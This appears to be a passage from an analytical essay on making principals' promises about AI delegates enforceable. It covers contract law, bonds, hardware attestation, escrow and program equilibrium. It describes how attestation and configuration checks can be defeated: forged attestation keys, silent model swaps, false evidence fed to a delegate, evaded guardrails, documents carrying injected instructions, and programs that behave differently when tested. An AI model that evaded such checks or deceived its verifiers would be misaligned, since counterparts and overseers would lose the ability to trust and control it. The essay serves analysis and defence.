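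The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with AI systems in mind, and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and explains that the article does not displace agency law.

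This covers a delegate that runs on a developer's machines. The guide distinguishes using a system from operating it, and lists factors that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By all of them, the user here is the furniture maker. It would still owe the price if the developer retired the model on 10 April. If the furniture maker instead told the delegate to refuse payment, the refusal would count as the furniture maker's own.

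Article 7 only identifies the person behind an action, and ordinary contract law then determines what that person owes. A furniture maker might argue that it never intended what its delegate agreed to. The optional article 8 would help if, for instance, a fault had led the delegate to offer the metalworks a hundred times the usual price. The metalworks could not rely on that offer if the furniture maker could not reasonably have expected it and the metalworks knew or should have known that the furniture maker did not expect it. The article would not help a furniture maker that merely regrets an ordinary purchase.

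A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and there is little sign that states have enacted this one. The Commission adopted it in July 2024, and the secretariat's status report (UNCITRAL, 2025) listed no enactments for that year. An overview dated 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for it, but the overview also leaves out some older model laws, so this doesn't prove that no state has enacted it. By contrast, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

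The newer text may spread through the Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade (2025). The Cambridge International Law Journal reports that this model law also covers automated contracting, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts.

One tribunal has already held a firm responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, without relying on any special statute. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Under the policy on another page of the airline's website, passengers could not claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

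In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

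The decision is a modest precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and this difference affects how much a disappointed counterpart can recover.

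### Three promises a principal can make

The furniture maker could promise the metalworks an outcome, or it could promise something about the delegate.

| Promise | What a breach would look like | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The metalworks will receive the price by 15 April | No money arrives | The contract, the delivery note and a bank statement |
| This delegate will stay in charge of the payment until then | The furniture maker connects another model to the account, or shuts the delegate down | Records at the furniture maker or the developer showing which model ran and when |
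| Nobody will change the delegate's instructions before then | Someone adds a line telling the delegate to hold the payment | Reliable copies of the instructions from the day of signing and from every later change |

A promise of payment is the easiest to prove, because the metalworks has all the documents itself. It doesn't need to know whether the furniture maker reinstructed the delegate, replaced it or had a manager block the transfer. In *Moffatt*, too, the customer could use a screenshot of the chatbot's reply to prove what it had told him.

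The furniture maker could keep both of the other promises and still not pay. A manager might reject the transfer by hand without changing the delegate or its instructions, or the delegate might have had an instruction to cheat from the start, so that nobody needed to change anything. The furniture maker could also break both promises and pay on time, leaving the metalworks with a breach but no loss to claim for.

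Promises about the delegate are also hard to word. A delegate in regular use needs corrections and security updates, so a ban on every change would soon put an honest firm in breach. A ban on "material" changes would leave the parties arguing over what is material. If the developer retires the model, a firm that promised unconditionally to keep using it would be in breach through no choice of its own. In some cases, a legal duty of human oversight might also prevent a firm from promising not to interfere with its delegate.

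The furniture maker has most of the evidence and might have to produce it in a lawsuit. A tribunal can also draw conclusions from a party's failure to provide evidence. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and inferred that any missing evidence would not have helped the airline. A court might reason the same way if the furniture maker could not produce its instruction history. But the metalworks would first need some reason to think the instructions had changed.

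Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This hardly weakens a claim for an unpaid invoice, because the metalworks doesn't have to explain why the delegate failed to pay, but it is a bigger problem for a promise about how the delegate will behave.

The metalworks should therefore ask for a promise of the outcome whenever the parties can define and check it. Promises about the delegate are useful mainly when the parties can't do both. For example, if the metalworks sends confidential designs and wants the delegate to handle them carefully for years, it may never find out about a leak, so a promise to keep a careful delegate in place could be the best it can get.

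### Damages in the delivery game

The usual remedy for breach of contract is expectation damages, which put the injured party where performance would have put it. An unpaid metalworks has 0 instead of 3, so the court would award 3. We assume that the award also costs the furniture maker 3, and we ignore legal fees for now.

Let *c* be the chance that the metalworks recovers the damages. Revoking then costs the furniture maker 3*c* on average. A cost of 2 is enough to deter revocation, so *c* must be at least 2/3.

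The law can also help when it doesn't deter cheating. Even if the metalworks were certain that the furniture maker would cheat, it would deliver if *c* were at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the chance of payment. At *c* = 1/2, the furniture maker breaks its promise and expects 3.5, while the metalworks expects 1.5. The promise isn't credible, yet both firms do better than they would without a deal. Defenders of the legal view can fairly point out that the counterpart needs a good enough prospect of payment or compensation and doesn't have to believe the promise.

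These results depend on the metalworks being able to sue for breach of contract. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal aimed to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement. If the metalworks could sue only for being misled by the delegate, the same approach would restore the 1 it would have earned from ordinary work. The furniture maker would then keep 4 even if it lost every case, which is more than the 3 it gets by paying as promised. To deter a breach, the metalworks needs to show that the delegate's words formed part of a contract, and the attribution rules help it show this.

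### Bonds

A bond is money that the furniture maker deposits in advance and can forfeit if it breaks its promise. Let *B* be the size of the bond and *d* the chance that the furniture maker forfeits it after a breach. The expected loss *dB* must again be at least 2 to deter a breach. If *d* = 0.8, the bond must be at least 2.5.

If the metalworks receives the forfeited bond, it can expect 2 even if the furniture maker cheats, so it would do better to deliver even to a firm it distrusts. It also doesn't have to find the furniture maker's assets after a breach, because a third party already holds the money. The third party should be neutral, since a metalworks that held the bond itself might be tempted to keep it after being paid. A bank, an escrow company or a smart contract could hold it.

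Mistakes make bonds more expensive. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the holder wrongly takes the bond from a furniture maker that has paid. The bond then has to satisfy (0.8 − 0.05)*B* ≥ 2, which raises the minimum to about 2.67. An honest furniture maker loses about 0.13 on average and ends with 2.87, still far more than the 1 it would get without a deal.

Promises about the delegate also take a much larger bond to enforce than promises to pay. If the furniture maker stands to gain 2 by secretly changing its delegate's instructions, and the metalworks has only a one in five chance of proving the change, the bond has to be 10. This is more than three times what the metalworks loses if it goes unpaid. Few firms would tie up that much money, and courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. They are less likely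 to object to the bond of 2.5 for non-payment, which is smaller than the loss.

### Claims too small to pursue

Legal fees can make small deals not worth suing over. Suppose a unit is again worth €10,000, and a lawsuit costs the metalworks €15,000 whatever the result and gives it an 80 per cent chance of recovering its damages. It can expect to recover €24,000, so suing is worthwhile. On a deal a tenth of the size, it can expect only €2,400, so it won't sue. The furniture maker can work this out too, so the prospect of a lawsuit won't deter it.

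With these figures, the metalworks will sue only if a unit is worth at least €6,250, and at that value the furniture maker gains €12,500 by not paying. Even if the furniture maker could cheat only through a retraining that cost €5,000, neither that cost nor the threat of a lawsuit would deter it from cheating on deals where it could gain between €5,000 and €12,500. If revoking cost less, this range would start lower.

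AI delegates could make this worse. With one instruction, a firm can withhold small sums from hundreds of suppliers, none of which would find it worthwhile to sue. A human purchasing department could do the same, but more people would have to cooperate, and one of them might object.

Defenders of the legal view reply that small claims don't need an expensive court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided the case from documents without an oral hearing. Air Canada had to reimburse the C$125 in tribunal fees, and Moffatt could file the order with the provincial court to enforce it. Suppliers could also write a similarly cheap procedure into their contracts, or sell their unpaid invoices to a firm that sues over many invoices together. These options work best when the debtor is easy to find and has money.

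### Foreign and anonymous principals

If the furniture maker is in another country, the metalworks may win a judgment at home that a foreign court won't enforce. If that leaves its chance of recovery below 1/3, the metalworks would not deliver to a firm that it expects to cheat.

Commercial lawyers have long used arbitration agreements to make contracts enforceable across borders. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member states must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. UNCITRAL's overview lists Brazil, China, Germany and India among the many parties, but not Eritrea or Namibia. Arbitration still costs money, and a dishonest principal could sign its contracts through a company with no assets, which would make any award against that company worthless.

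Anonymity is harder to overcome. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system, but the metalworks can't sue that person without knowing who it is. For a load of brackets, the delivery address would offer a clue. But if two delegates exchange data for payment, they might never reveal whom they act for, and the chance of recovering damages would then be close to zero.

Defenders can reply that nobody has to deal with an anonymous delegate. A counterpart can insist on a firm's name and proof that the firm is responsible for the delegate, and otherwise refuse to deal or ask for a bond. This is a sensible policy, but a counterpart that accepts a bond is relying on the bond instead of the court.

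### Terms too vague to enforce

Courts enforce contract terms, but a cooperative disposition covers much more than the parties write down. Suppose the furniture maker's delegate assures the metalworks that it will "be fair" if steel prices rise before the next order. A constrained maximizer in Gauthier's sense might share the extra cost without having promised a particular sum. A court would first have to decide what the parties had agreed, and might find nothing definite enough to enforce. The guide to UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves this requirement of certainty in place, including for contracts in computer code.

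Better drafting can deal with some of these cases. For example, the parties could link the price of the next order to a published steel index. Under article 6 of the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because a term depends on a data source that keeps changing. AI delegates may also make it easy to negotiate detailed terms that two human buyers would have left out.

However, some of what the metalworks hopes for is hard to reduce to a formula. It may want the furniture maker to mention a design problem early, or to interpret an ambiguous drawing reasonably. Courts sometimes require good faith, but a supplier that has to prove bad faith is in a much weaker position than one with an unpaid invoice. An honest delegate would be most valuable for this kind of cooperation, but if the furniture maker replaces the delegate, this is also the kind the law gives the metalworks the least help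 in securing.

### Agreements to release each other

The argument that renegotiation destroys commitments also bears on contracts, because the parties can usually cancel a contract if they both agree. Renegotiation does little harm in the delivery game, because the promise protects the metalworks, which will give up its claim only for something at least as valuable. If the metalworks has an even chance of winning in court, its claim is worth 1.5 before legal fees. The furniture maker might settle for that amount and keep 3.5, which is also what it could expect from a lawsuit.

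Release is a more serious problem when the contract is meant to reassure a third party. Suppose the furniture maker signs an agreement with the developer that neither of them will change the delegate before May, and shows it to the metalworks. The furniture maker and the developer could cancel it the day after the brackets arrive.

Making the metalworks a party to the agreement would solve this, because it would then have to consent to any change. The Restatement's rules on powers given as security offer another way. If a bank holds a power to pay the metalworks from the furniture maker's account, and holds it for the metalworks' benefit, the bank normally cannot end the power by surrendering it unless the metalworks consents.

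The metalworks' own delegate also poses a risk. The Model Law covers automated systems that modify or terminate contracts as well as those that form them. After delivery, the furniture maker's delegate might persuade the metalworks' delegate to accept half the price in full settlement. The rule that holds the furniture maker to its delegate's promise would then attribute the concession to the metalworks. Article 8, where a state has enacted it, would help only if the metalworks could not reasonably have expected the concession and the furniture maker knew or should have known that it was unexpected. The firms would be safer if they agreed at the start that a change to the price or the payment date takes effect only once a named employee on each side has signed it.

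## Proving by hardware which delegate is running

A promise not to change a delegate is hard to enforce in court, mainly because the furniture maker holds the records that would prove a breach. Some processors can produce this evidence themselves, in a form the machine's owner should not be able to fake. Supporters of a hardware solution hope it would also make the delegate's honesty worth relying on. If the metalworks can check which program is running, and the furniture maker cannot alter that program, the delegate that the metalworks tested in February is the one that will pay in April.

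The evidence would be useful even if it only supported a claim for breach. In the earlier example, the metalworks had a one in five chance of proving a secret change to the delegate's instructions, so the furniture maker had to post a bond of 10. If hardware evidence raised that chance to four in five, a bond of 2.5 would be enough.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner should not be able to read or alter the code running there, even with full control of the rest of the computer. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this lets a cloud company run the chip while the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

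The metalworks can't look inside the furniture maker's server, so it also needs remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it loaded. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure. In the delivery game it would go like this:

1. The furniture maker publishes the delegate's program and loads it into an enclave.
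2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short string that comes out completely different if anyone alters a single character. Engineers call this the measurement.
3. The metalworks sends the delegate a question. The program answers and requests an attestation, which contains the measurement and a second hash covering the question and the answer.
4. The hardware signs the attestation with a key that the furniture maker can't reach. A chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer or to the cloud company that supplies the enclave.
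5. The metalworks checks the signature, computes the hash of the published program for itself and compares it with the measurement. It also checks that the second hash matches the question it sent and the answer it received.

If everything matches, the published program produced this answer to this question. Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the program in ten trials, the attestation in a hundred, and the answer in another hundred, and the checks caught every change.

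The metalworks still has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and to guard its signing keys, and to trust whoever read the published program to have understood it.

### What the proof has to cover

An AI delegate's behaviour depends on much more than one program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that an agent's system prompt, tools and credentials can all change while the underlying model stays the same. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of this kind of hardware, list the parts of an agent that need protection. Any part that the proof leaves out gives the furniture maker a way to avoid paying:

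| Part of the delegate | What the furniture maker could do if the proof leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Retrain the model or connect another one |
| System prompt | Add a line telling the delegate to hold payments to the metalworks |
| Tools | Install a payment tool that reports a transfer without making it |
| Memory | Insert a record showing that the invoice has already been paid |
| Keys and accounts | Log in as the delegate and empty the account |

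Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component does not protect the others. For example, large models usually run on graphics processors, so the weights leave the protected area unless the graphics processor has its own protection, as Nvidia's H100 does. They conclude that several of the building blocks look ready for limited uses, but no established framework yet combines them to protect a whole agent.

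Firms may also want to keep parts of a delegate secret. The furniture maker's system prompt might include the highest price it will pay, so the firm could reveal only the prompt's hash. The metalworks could then confirm that the prompt is the same in April as in February, but not whether it had included an instruction to cheat after delivery from the start. To rule this out, the metalworks would need to read the prompt or find a reviewer whom both firms trust to read it.

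### The TEE_HEE experiment

In 2024, a team from Nous Research, an AI developer, and Teleport/Flashbots, a group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, used an enclave to give a chatbot called TEE_HEE sole control of a Twitter account. Other chatbots already had popular accounts, but anyone with the password could post in the bot's name without followers knowing. The team wanted to prove that nobody, including themselves, was interfering.

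They started with their own email and Twitter accounts, and had to give up access to both in a way that outsiders could check. They chose an email provider that allows accounts with no recovery option, so that nobody could get back in through a forgotten-password link.

The team gave the login details to a program in an Intel enclave, and the program operated a web browser by itself. It confirmed that the email account had no recovery options and replaced the account's password with one generated inside the enclave. It then logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, and linked the Twitter account to the locked email address. To close the remaining ways back in, it deleted any phone number and disconnected all apps and open sessions. It then obtained an access token, which it used to post every thirty minutes. The program also generated the private key to an Ethereum address and kept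 it inside the enclave.

Immediately after the password change, the hardware produced an attestation that included the name of the Twitter account. Anyone could therefore check that this program had taken over this account, but they had to read the source code and compare hashes. The team's write-up still had "TODO" in place of three of the links a checker would want.

The team left several parts of the system open to change:

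| Part of TEE_HEE | Who could still change or stop it |
|---|---|
| Email and Twitter passwords | Nobody for seven days, after which the program printed them in a log for the team |
| The agent's code and stored memory | Nobody while the machine was running |
| Language model | OpenRouter, the outside service that handled the model requests |
| Twitter account | Twitter, which could suspend it |
| The machine | The team, who could switch it off at any time |

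Followers therefore had good evidence about who could post but much weaker evidence about which model wrote the posts. The program in the enclave only sent requests to OpenRouter and received replies, so its measurement would have stayed the same if OpenRouter had passed the requests to a different model. Nous Research acknowledges that the team relied on OpenRouter to run the right model.

Now suppose the furniture maker's delegate has the same control over an account containing the price of the brackets. If the furniture maker switches the delegate off and nobody can recover the account, the furniture maker has the brackets but has lost the money. That leaves it with 3, the same as if it had paid, so it gains nothing by switching the delegate off.

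If a timed release has the delegate hand back the password seven days after the firms sign, the furniture maker can empty the account in March, weeks before the payment falls due. The release would have to come after 15 April. But without any release, a broken power supply could cost an honest furniture maker the whole price and leave the metalworks unpaid too. It would also be hard to find a bank that refuses to let its own customer back into an account. An Ethereum address would work better than a bank account, because whoever holds the private key controls the money.

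### Changes after the proof

An attestation describes the program only at the time the hardware signed it, so the furniture maker could let the metalworks test an attested delegate in February and connect a different one in March.

The metalworks could guard against this by repeating the check. In the system built by Jin and colleagues, every answer comes with a new attestation. The checker must also make sure that an attestation is not an old one being resent, a requirement that Forough and colleagues call freshness. They compare seven systems in detail and find that none fully meets it.

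Even perfect repeated checks, however, would protect the metalworks only until the lorry leaves.

The other approach is to tie a key to the measured code. The delegate's program generates a key pair inside the enclave, keeps the private key there and includes the public key in the attestation. If the payment account accepts only orders signed with that private key, a replacement delegate cannot spend the money, even if nobody is watching. The metalworks could use a public registry of agents to look up which firm the key belongs to, but the registry would not stop a replacement from spending the money.

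The metalworks would still have to read the published program to see when it gives up the key. Software needs updates, and a program might pass its key to any new version the furniture maker has approved. The furniture maker could then approve a version that cheats. A stricter program might require the metalworks' approval as well. It might instead accept no updates before the payment date, but that would leave any security flaw in place until then.

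### Attesting only a guardrail

Jin and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by attesting less of the software. Their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, is for developers who want to show that they use a particular safety filter without revealing how their agent works. The filter, or guardrail, is a public program that screens the agent's messages and can restrict its use of tools. The hardware measures the guardrail and the software around it, and the developer then loads a private agent that the hardware does not measure.

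The test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the hardware. Answers and guardrail checks took 34 per cent longer on average with an enclave than without one. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would have been enough without an enclave.

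That is still less than $5 a day, which hardly matters on an order for ten thousand brackets. But this is the price of a machine that sends queries to outside models, as TEE_HEE did. Running a large model inside the protected area would take far more expensive hardware.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also look for ways around it and still present a valid proof.

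This design would do little for an unpaid supplier. A guardrail can only block actions, so the furniture maker can cheat by having its private agent do nothing when the invoice arrives. The design suits promises not to do something. If the metalworks sends confidential drawings, for example, an attested guardrail could stop the delegate from emailing them to a competitor, provided the guardrail recognises the drawings and controls every channel the delegate could use to send them.

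### Why known code does not guarantee conduct

A programmer can read an ordinary payment program and work out when it will pay, but nobody can work out what a language model will do by reading the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and conclude that a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

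Forough and colleagues make a similar point about bad goals. An enclave gives a dishonest delegate the same protection as an honest one, and if somebody tampered with the weights before the hardware measured them, the attestation will still look normal.

However, attestation makes testing more useful. If the weights are public, the metalworks can run its own copy of the model and see how often the copy pays. If it pays in all of 300 random tests, the metalworks can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than 1 per cent of the time in similar cases. Without attestation, the metalworks would have no assurance that the furniture maker was using the model it had tested.

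The furniture maker, however, can choose what the delegate sees. Without changing the program, it could send the delegate a false inspection report stating that the brackets have cracked, and an honest delegate might well withhold payment. The furniture maker could also test false reports on its own copy of the model until one worked. Locking the delegate's code doesn't prevent this deception. In the formula *q*(1 − *r*), the deception lowers *q*, the chance that the delegate pays if nobody revokes it.

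The firms could limit the evidence the delegate accepts, for instance to a delivery note signed by the haulier and a report from an independent inspector. Each rule makes payment more predictable but leaves the model less to decide, and with enough rules an ordinary program could do the job.

### Silent substitution of the model

Many principals rent their models, so the company that runs the model can also replace it. A provider might save money by serving a smaller model under the same name. The customer may not notice, and the counterpart is even less likely to.

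Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how well configuration checks catch such changes in simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before an agent's model runs, their software compares the model, a designated tool and a hash of the system prompt with an approved list. In 75 trials, they replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the check, the software stopped the replacement every time. Without it, the substitute did the work in every trial and nothing stopped it.

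The check also stopped every trial with an edited system prompt. Without it, the model's own refusals stopped 27 per cent. For tampered tools, the check raised the share of trials stopped from 81 to 100 per cent. But it made no difference to malicious instructions hidden in documents, which succeeded about half the time either way. A false inspection report would pose a similar problem for the metalworks.

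The perfect score for replaced models is less impressive than it looks because the simulation ran as a single process with no protected hardware, so the software always had a truthful record of which model was running. In a real deployment, the machine hosting the agent would report its own configuration, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect false reports from a compromised host. The system could catch an employee who swapped the model without permission, but not a furniture maker or provider that controlled the host and lied about which model was running. The simulation also checked the configuration only once, when a request first arrived.

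To catch a dishonest provider, the metalworks would need an attestation from the provider's hardware that ties each answer to a particular model. Without one, the metalworks could send test questions to the provider and to a genuine copy of the model and compare the answers, but a provider that recognised the questions could use the genuine model for those and the cheaper one for everything else.

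### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the hardware protects its signing keys, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that it may not. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it available second-hand. With a key taken from an Intel machine that had the highest trust rating, they could sign false attestations for any software. They also ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's check for protected graphics processors.

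TEE_HEE ran on dstack, a software framework for Intel enclaves. Chuang and colleagues report that their attack breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack. Someone with the equipment and access to the machine could therefore have forged the kind of proof that TEE_HEE's followers relied on.

TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that builds on this hardware. The essay also says that WireTap, an earlier attack on older Intel servers, took less than 45 minutes and had similar equipment costs. Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the university where some of the attack's discoverers work.

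In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its technology is not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. The essay reports that AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update cannot fix the underlying problem on existing processors.

Another cheap physical attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes forging attestations on Intel's technology with a device that takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the device's cost at less than $200 and reports a more limited effect on AMD's version. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. Both manufacturers again said the attack was outside the threats they defend against because it requires physical access.

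Their position makes more sense for an ordinary cloud customer, whose attacker would first have to get into a guarded data centre, whereas the furniture maker may own the server and have the key to the room.

Other attacks require control of the server's software but no physical access, and manufacturers can usually issue updates for them. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack that lets a server's operator run code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released updates for most affected processors in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (2026) reports that a second attack, Fabricked, could forge attestations and worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates for Fabricked too.

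The same team at ETH Zurich then found another way to forge AMD attestations, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026). When the method became public in November, AMD had a fix for one layer of the software but planned to give server makers the remaining fixes in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026). Attestations can include the version of the security software, so the metalworks could refuse to deal with a machine that lacked the latest update. But while part of a fix is still unreleased, even a fully updated machine may be vulnerable.

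### Why a fixed attack cost protects only small deals

Suppose forging attestations costs the furniture maker €3,000, including a technician's time. Like the cost of retraining, this is enough to deter cheating on a single small deal but not on the bracket order, where the furniture maker gains €20,000 by not paying.

The furniture maker also needs to extract a key only once. If the gain from each deal is *g* and the same key can support *n* deals, the attack pays when *ng* is more than €3,000. With a gain of €200 per deal, it breaks even at 15 deals. If a purchasing delegate had 400 such payments outstanding, the furniture maker could gain €80,000.

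A stolen key is worse for the counterpart than a retrained delegate. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they stole to sign false attestations on any processor, so insisting on a separate machine for its order would not protect the metalworks. The key also remains useful for later deals unless somebody notices the forgery and stops accepting the key. A small supplier can't tell how many other deals the same key can be used for, so it can't conclude that its own invoice is too small to be worth attacking.

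### Checking who has the machine

The metalworks could reduce this risk by refusing to rely on a machine in the furniture maker's building. But an attestation from the processor alone does not show where the machine is. As the essay on physical integrity explains, Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use, so someone could run it at home and get an attestation that looked the same.

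Amazon and Microsoft provide the missing evidence by signing statements that show a program is running in their data centres. Intel has designed a way for any data centre to do this, but the essay reports that the necessary tools were not yet available. It also finds that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, and that none was willing to rely on a valid attestation alone.

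The metalworks would then be relying on a cloud company as well as a chip manufacturer. That may be reasonable, because a large cloud company has little to gain from helping a customer avoid paying for brackets and could lose much more business if anyone found out. With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the metalworks would depend entirely on Amazon because, according to the essay, they do not encrypt the machine's memory.

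The furniture maker would still be the cloud company's customer and could cancel the machine the day the brackets arrived. Forough and colleagues confirm that this kind of hardware does not protect an enclave from being shut down. Cancelling would cost the furniture maker nothing unless it had locked the price of the brackets in the delegate's account.

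## Placing the delegate's code beyond the principal's reach

Locking away the payment in advance is a form of escrow. In an ordinary escrow, a third party holds money until both sides have done what they promised. With AI delegates, the parties could put the money, the code that decides whether to pay, or both in escrow. The furniture maker would give up control of whatever is in escrow before the metalworks ships, and could not regain it until after the payment date.

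### Program equilibrium

The theory behind this idea comes from Tennenholtz (2004), who studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and then picks an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the delivery game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Players who choose actions directly will both defect. Now suppose they submit programs that choose for them. One such program, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.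 If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The delivery game needs a simpler program than the copy rule because the metalworks acts first. The furniture maker could submit code that pays when the brackets arrive, and the metalworks could read it and ship. The copy rule is useful when two delegates have to act at the same moment, for instance to exchange data, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

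Comparing source code is a crude test, since one extra blank line makes two CliqueBots defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues also study DupocBot, a sturdier program from earlier research. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two DupocBots meet, each seems to need the other's answer first, but a theorem in logic shows that both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will.

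### What happens if a player can resubmit

Suppose both players have submitted CliqueBot, and each program has read the other and found an exact copy. One player then replaces her program with one that always defects. The other program has already finished its check, so it cooperates, and she gets 5. If both players can do this, both will, and each will get 1.

Replacing the delegate's code benefits the principal only if she does it after the programs have read each other's code for the last time. If they compared code again just before acting, CliqueBot would detect the difference and defect, and her payoff would be at most 1.

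Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always switch to a program that looks the same to her opponent but takes whichever action she wants. She can make such a switch by secretly replacing her program after her opponent last reads it. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

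A player whose program can be tested but not read can also cheat by changing what the program does on inputs the opponent has not tried. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. A delegate that paid in every test might therefore still keep the money when it received an invoice for real brackets.

The theorem assumes that the program each player submits is the one that will run, so it does not make programs binding. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) likewise lists code that someone can modify after inspection among the difficulties for commitments of this type. An escrow has to prevent such changes from when the lorry leaves until the metalworks is paid.

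### A neutral firm that runs the code

The furniture maker could give an escrow company a copy of its delegate and sole authority over the payment account. The company would run the delegate until 15 April and ignore any new instructions. This would require no new technology, but the escrow company could then do everything the furniture maker could do before.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that such mediators have a reason to take bribes. A mediator that vouches for an agent's contents could lie for money at little risk, since no single participant can prove the lie. The furniture maker gains 2 by not paying, so on the bracket order it could offer the escrow company up to €20,000. A company with thousands of customers would probably refuse, because it would lose much more business if the story came out. Sun and colleagues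 are less confident that reputation is enough, and point to the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions. Most of them work for blockchain companies or foundations, which offer the main alternative to a trusted mediator.

If the furniture maker rents its model, it can give the escrow company the instructions and the account details but not the weights, so the developer could still retire the model on 10 April. To prevent that, the firms would need a model with open weights or a developer willing to deposit a copy.

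### A smart contract that holds the money

A blockchain replaces the escrow company with a network of computers that all run the same code and must agree on the result. The furniture maker would pay the price into a smart contract before the lorry leaves. If the contract receives confirmation of delivery by 15 April, it pays the metalworks. Otherwise, it returns the money.

This arrangement locks up the money but not the delegate, because large language models need far too much computation to run on such a network. A contract could instead check a cryptographic proof that a particular model had produced a particular answer, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that this worked only for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. In practice, the contract would contain a short payment rule. The furniture maker could retrain or delete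 its delegate the next day without changing that rule, so the metalworks would not be affected.

The operators of the network's computers still have some power over the contract. Whichever operator assembles the next batch of transactions sees them in advance and chooses their order. Sun and colleagues describe how operators profit from this by simulating a trade and inserting one of their own just before or after it. A payment for brackets offers them little to exploit, but an operator that kept the confirmation out of every batch until after the deadline would trigger a refund. The firms can reduce this risk by leaving several days between the expected confirmation and the deadline.

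### Keys that can change a contract

The code stored at a blockchain address usually can't be changed, but developers get around this by splitting a smart contract in two. The first part holds the money and passes every request to a second part, which contains the rules. The first part also stores the second part's address, and anyone with the administrator key can replace it with the address of a contract containing different rules. Customers then keep using the same contract with the same balance, but under the new rules. This is much like connecting a new model to a delegate's old account.

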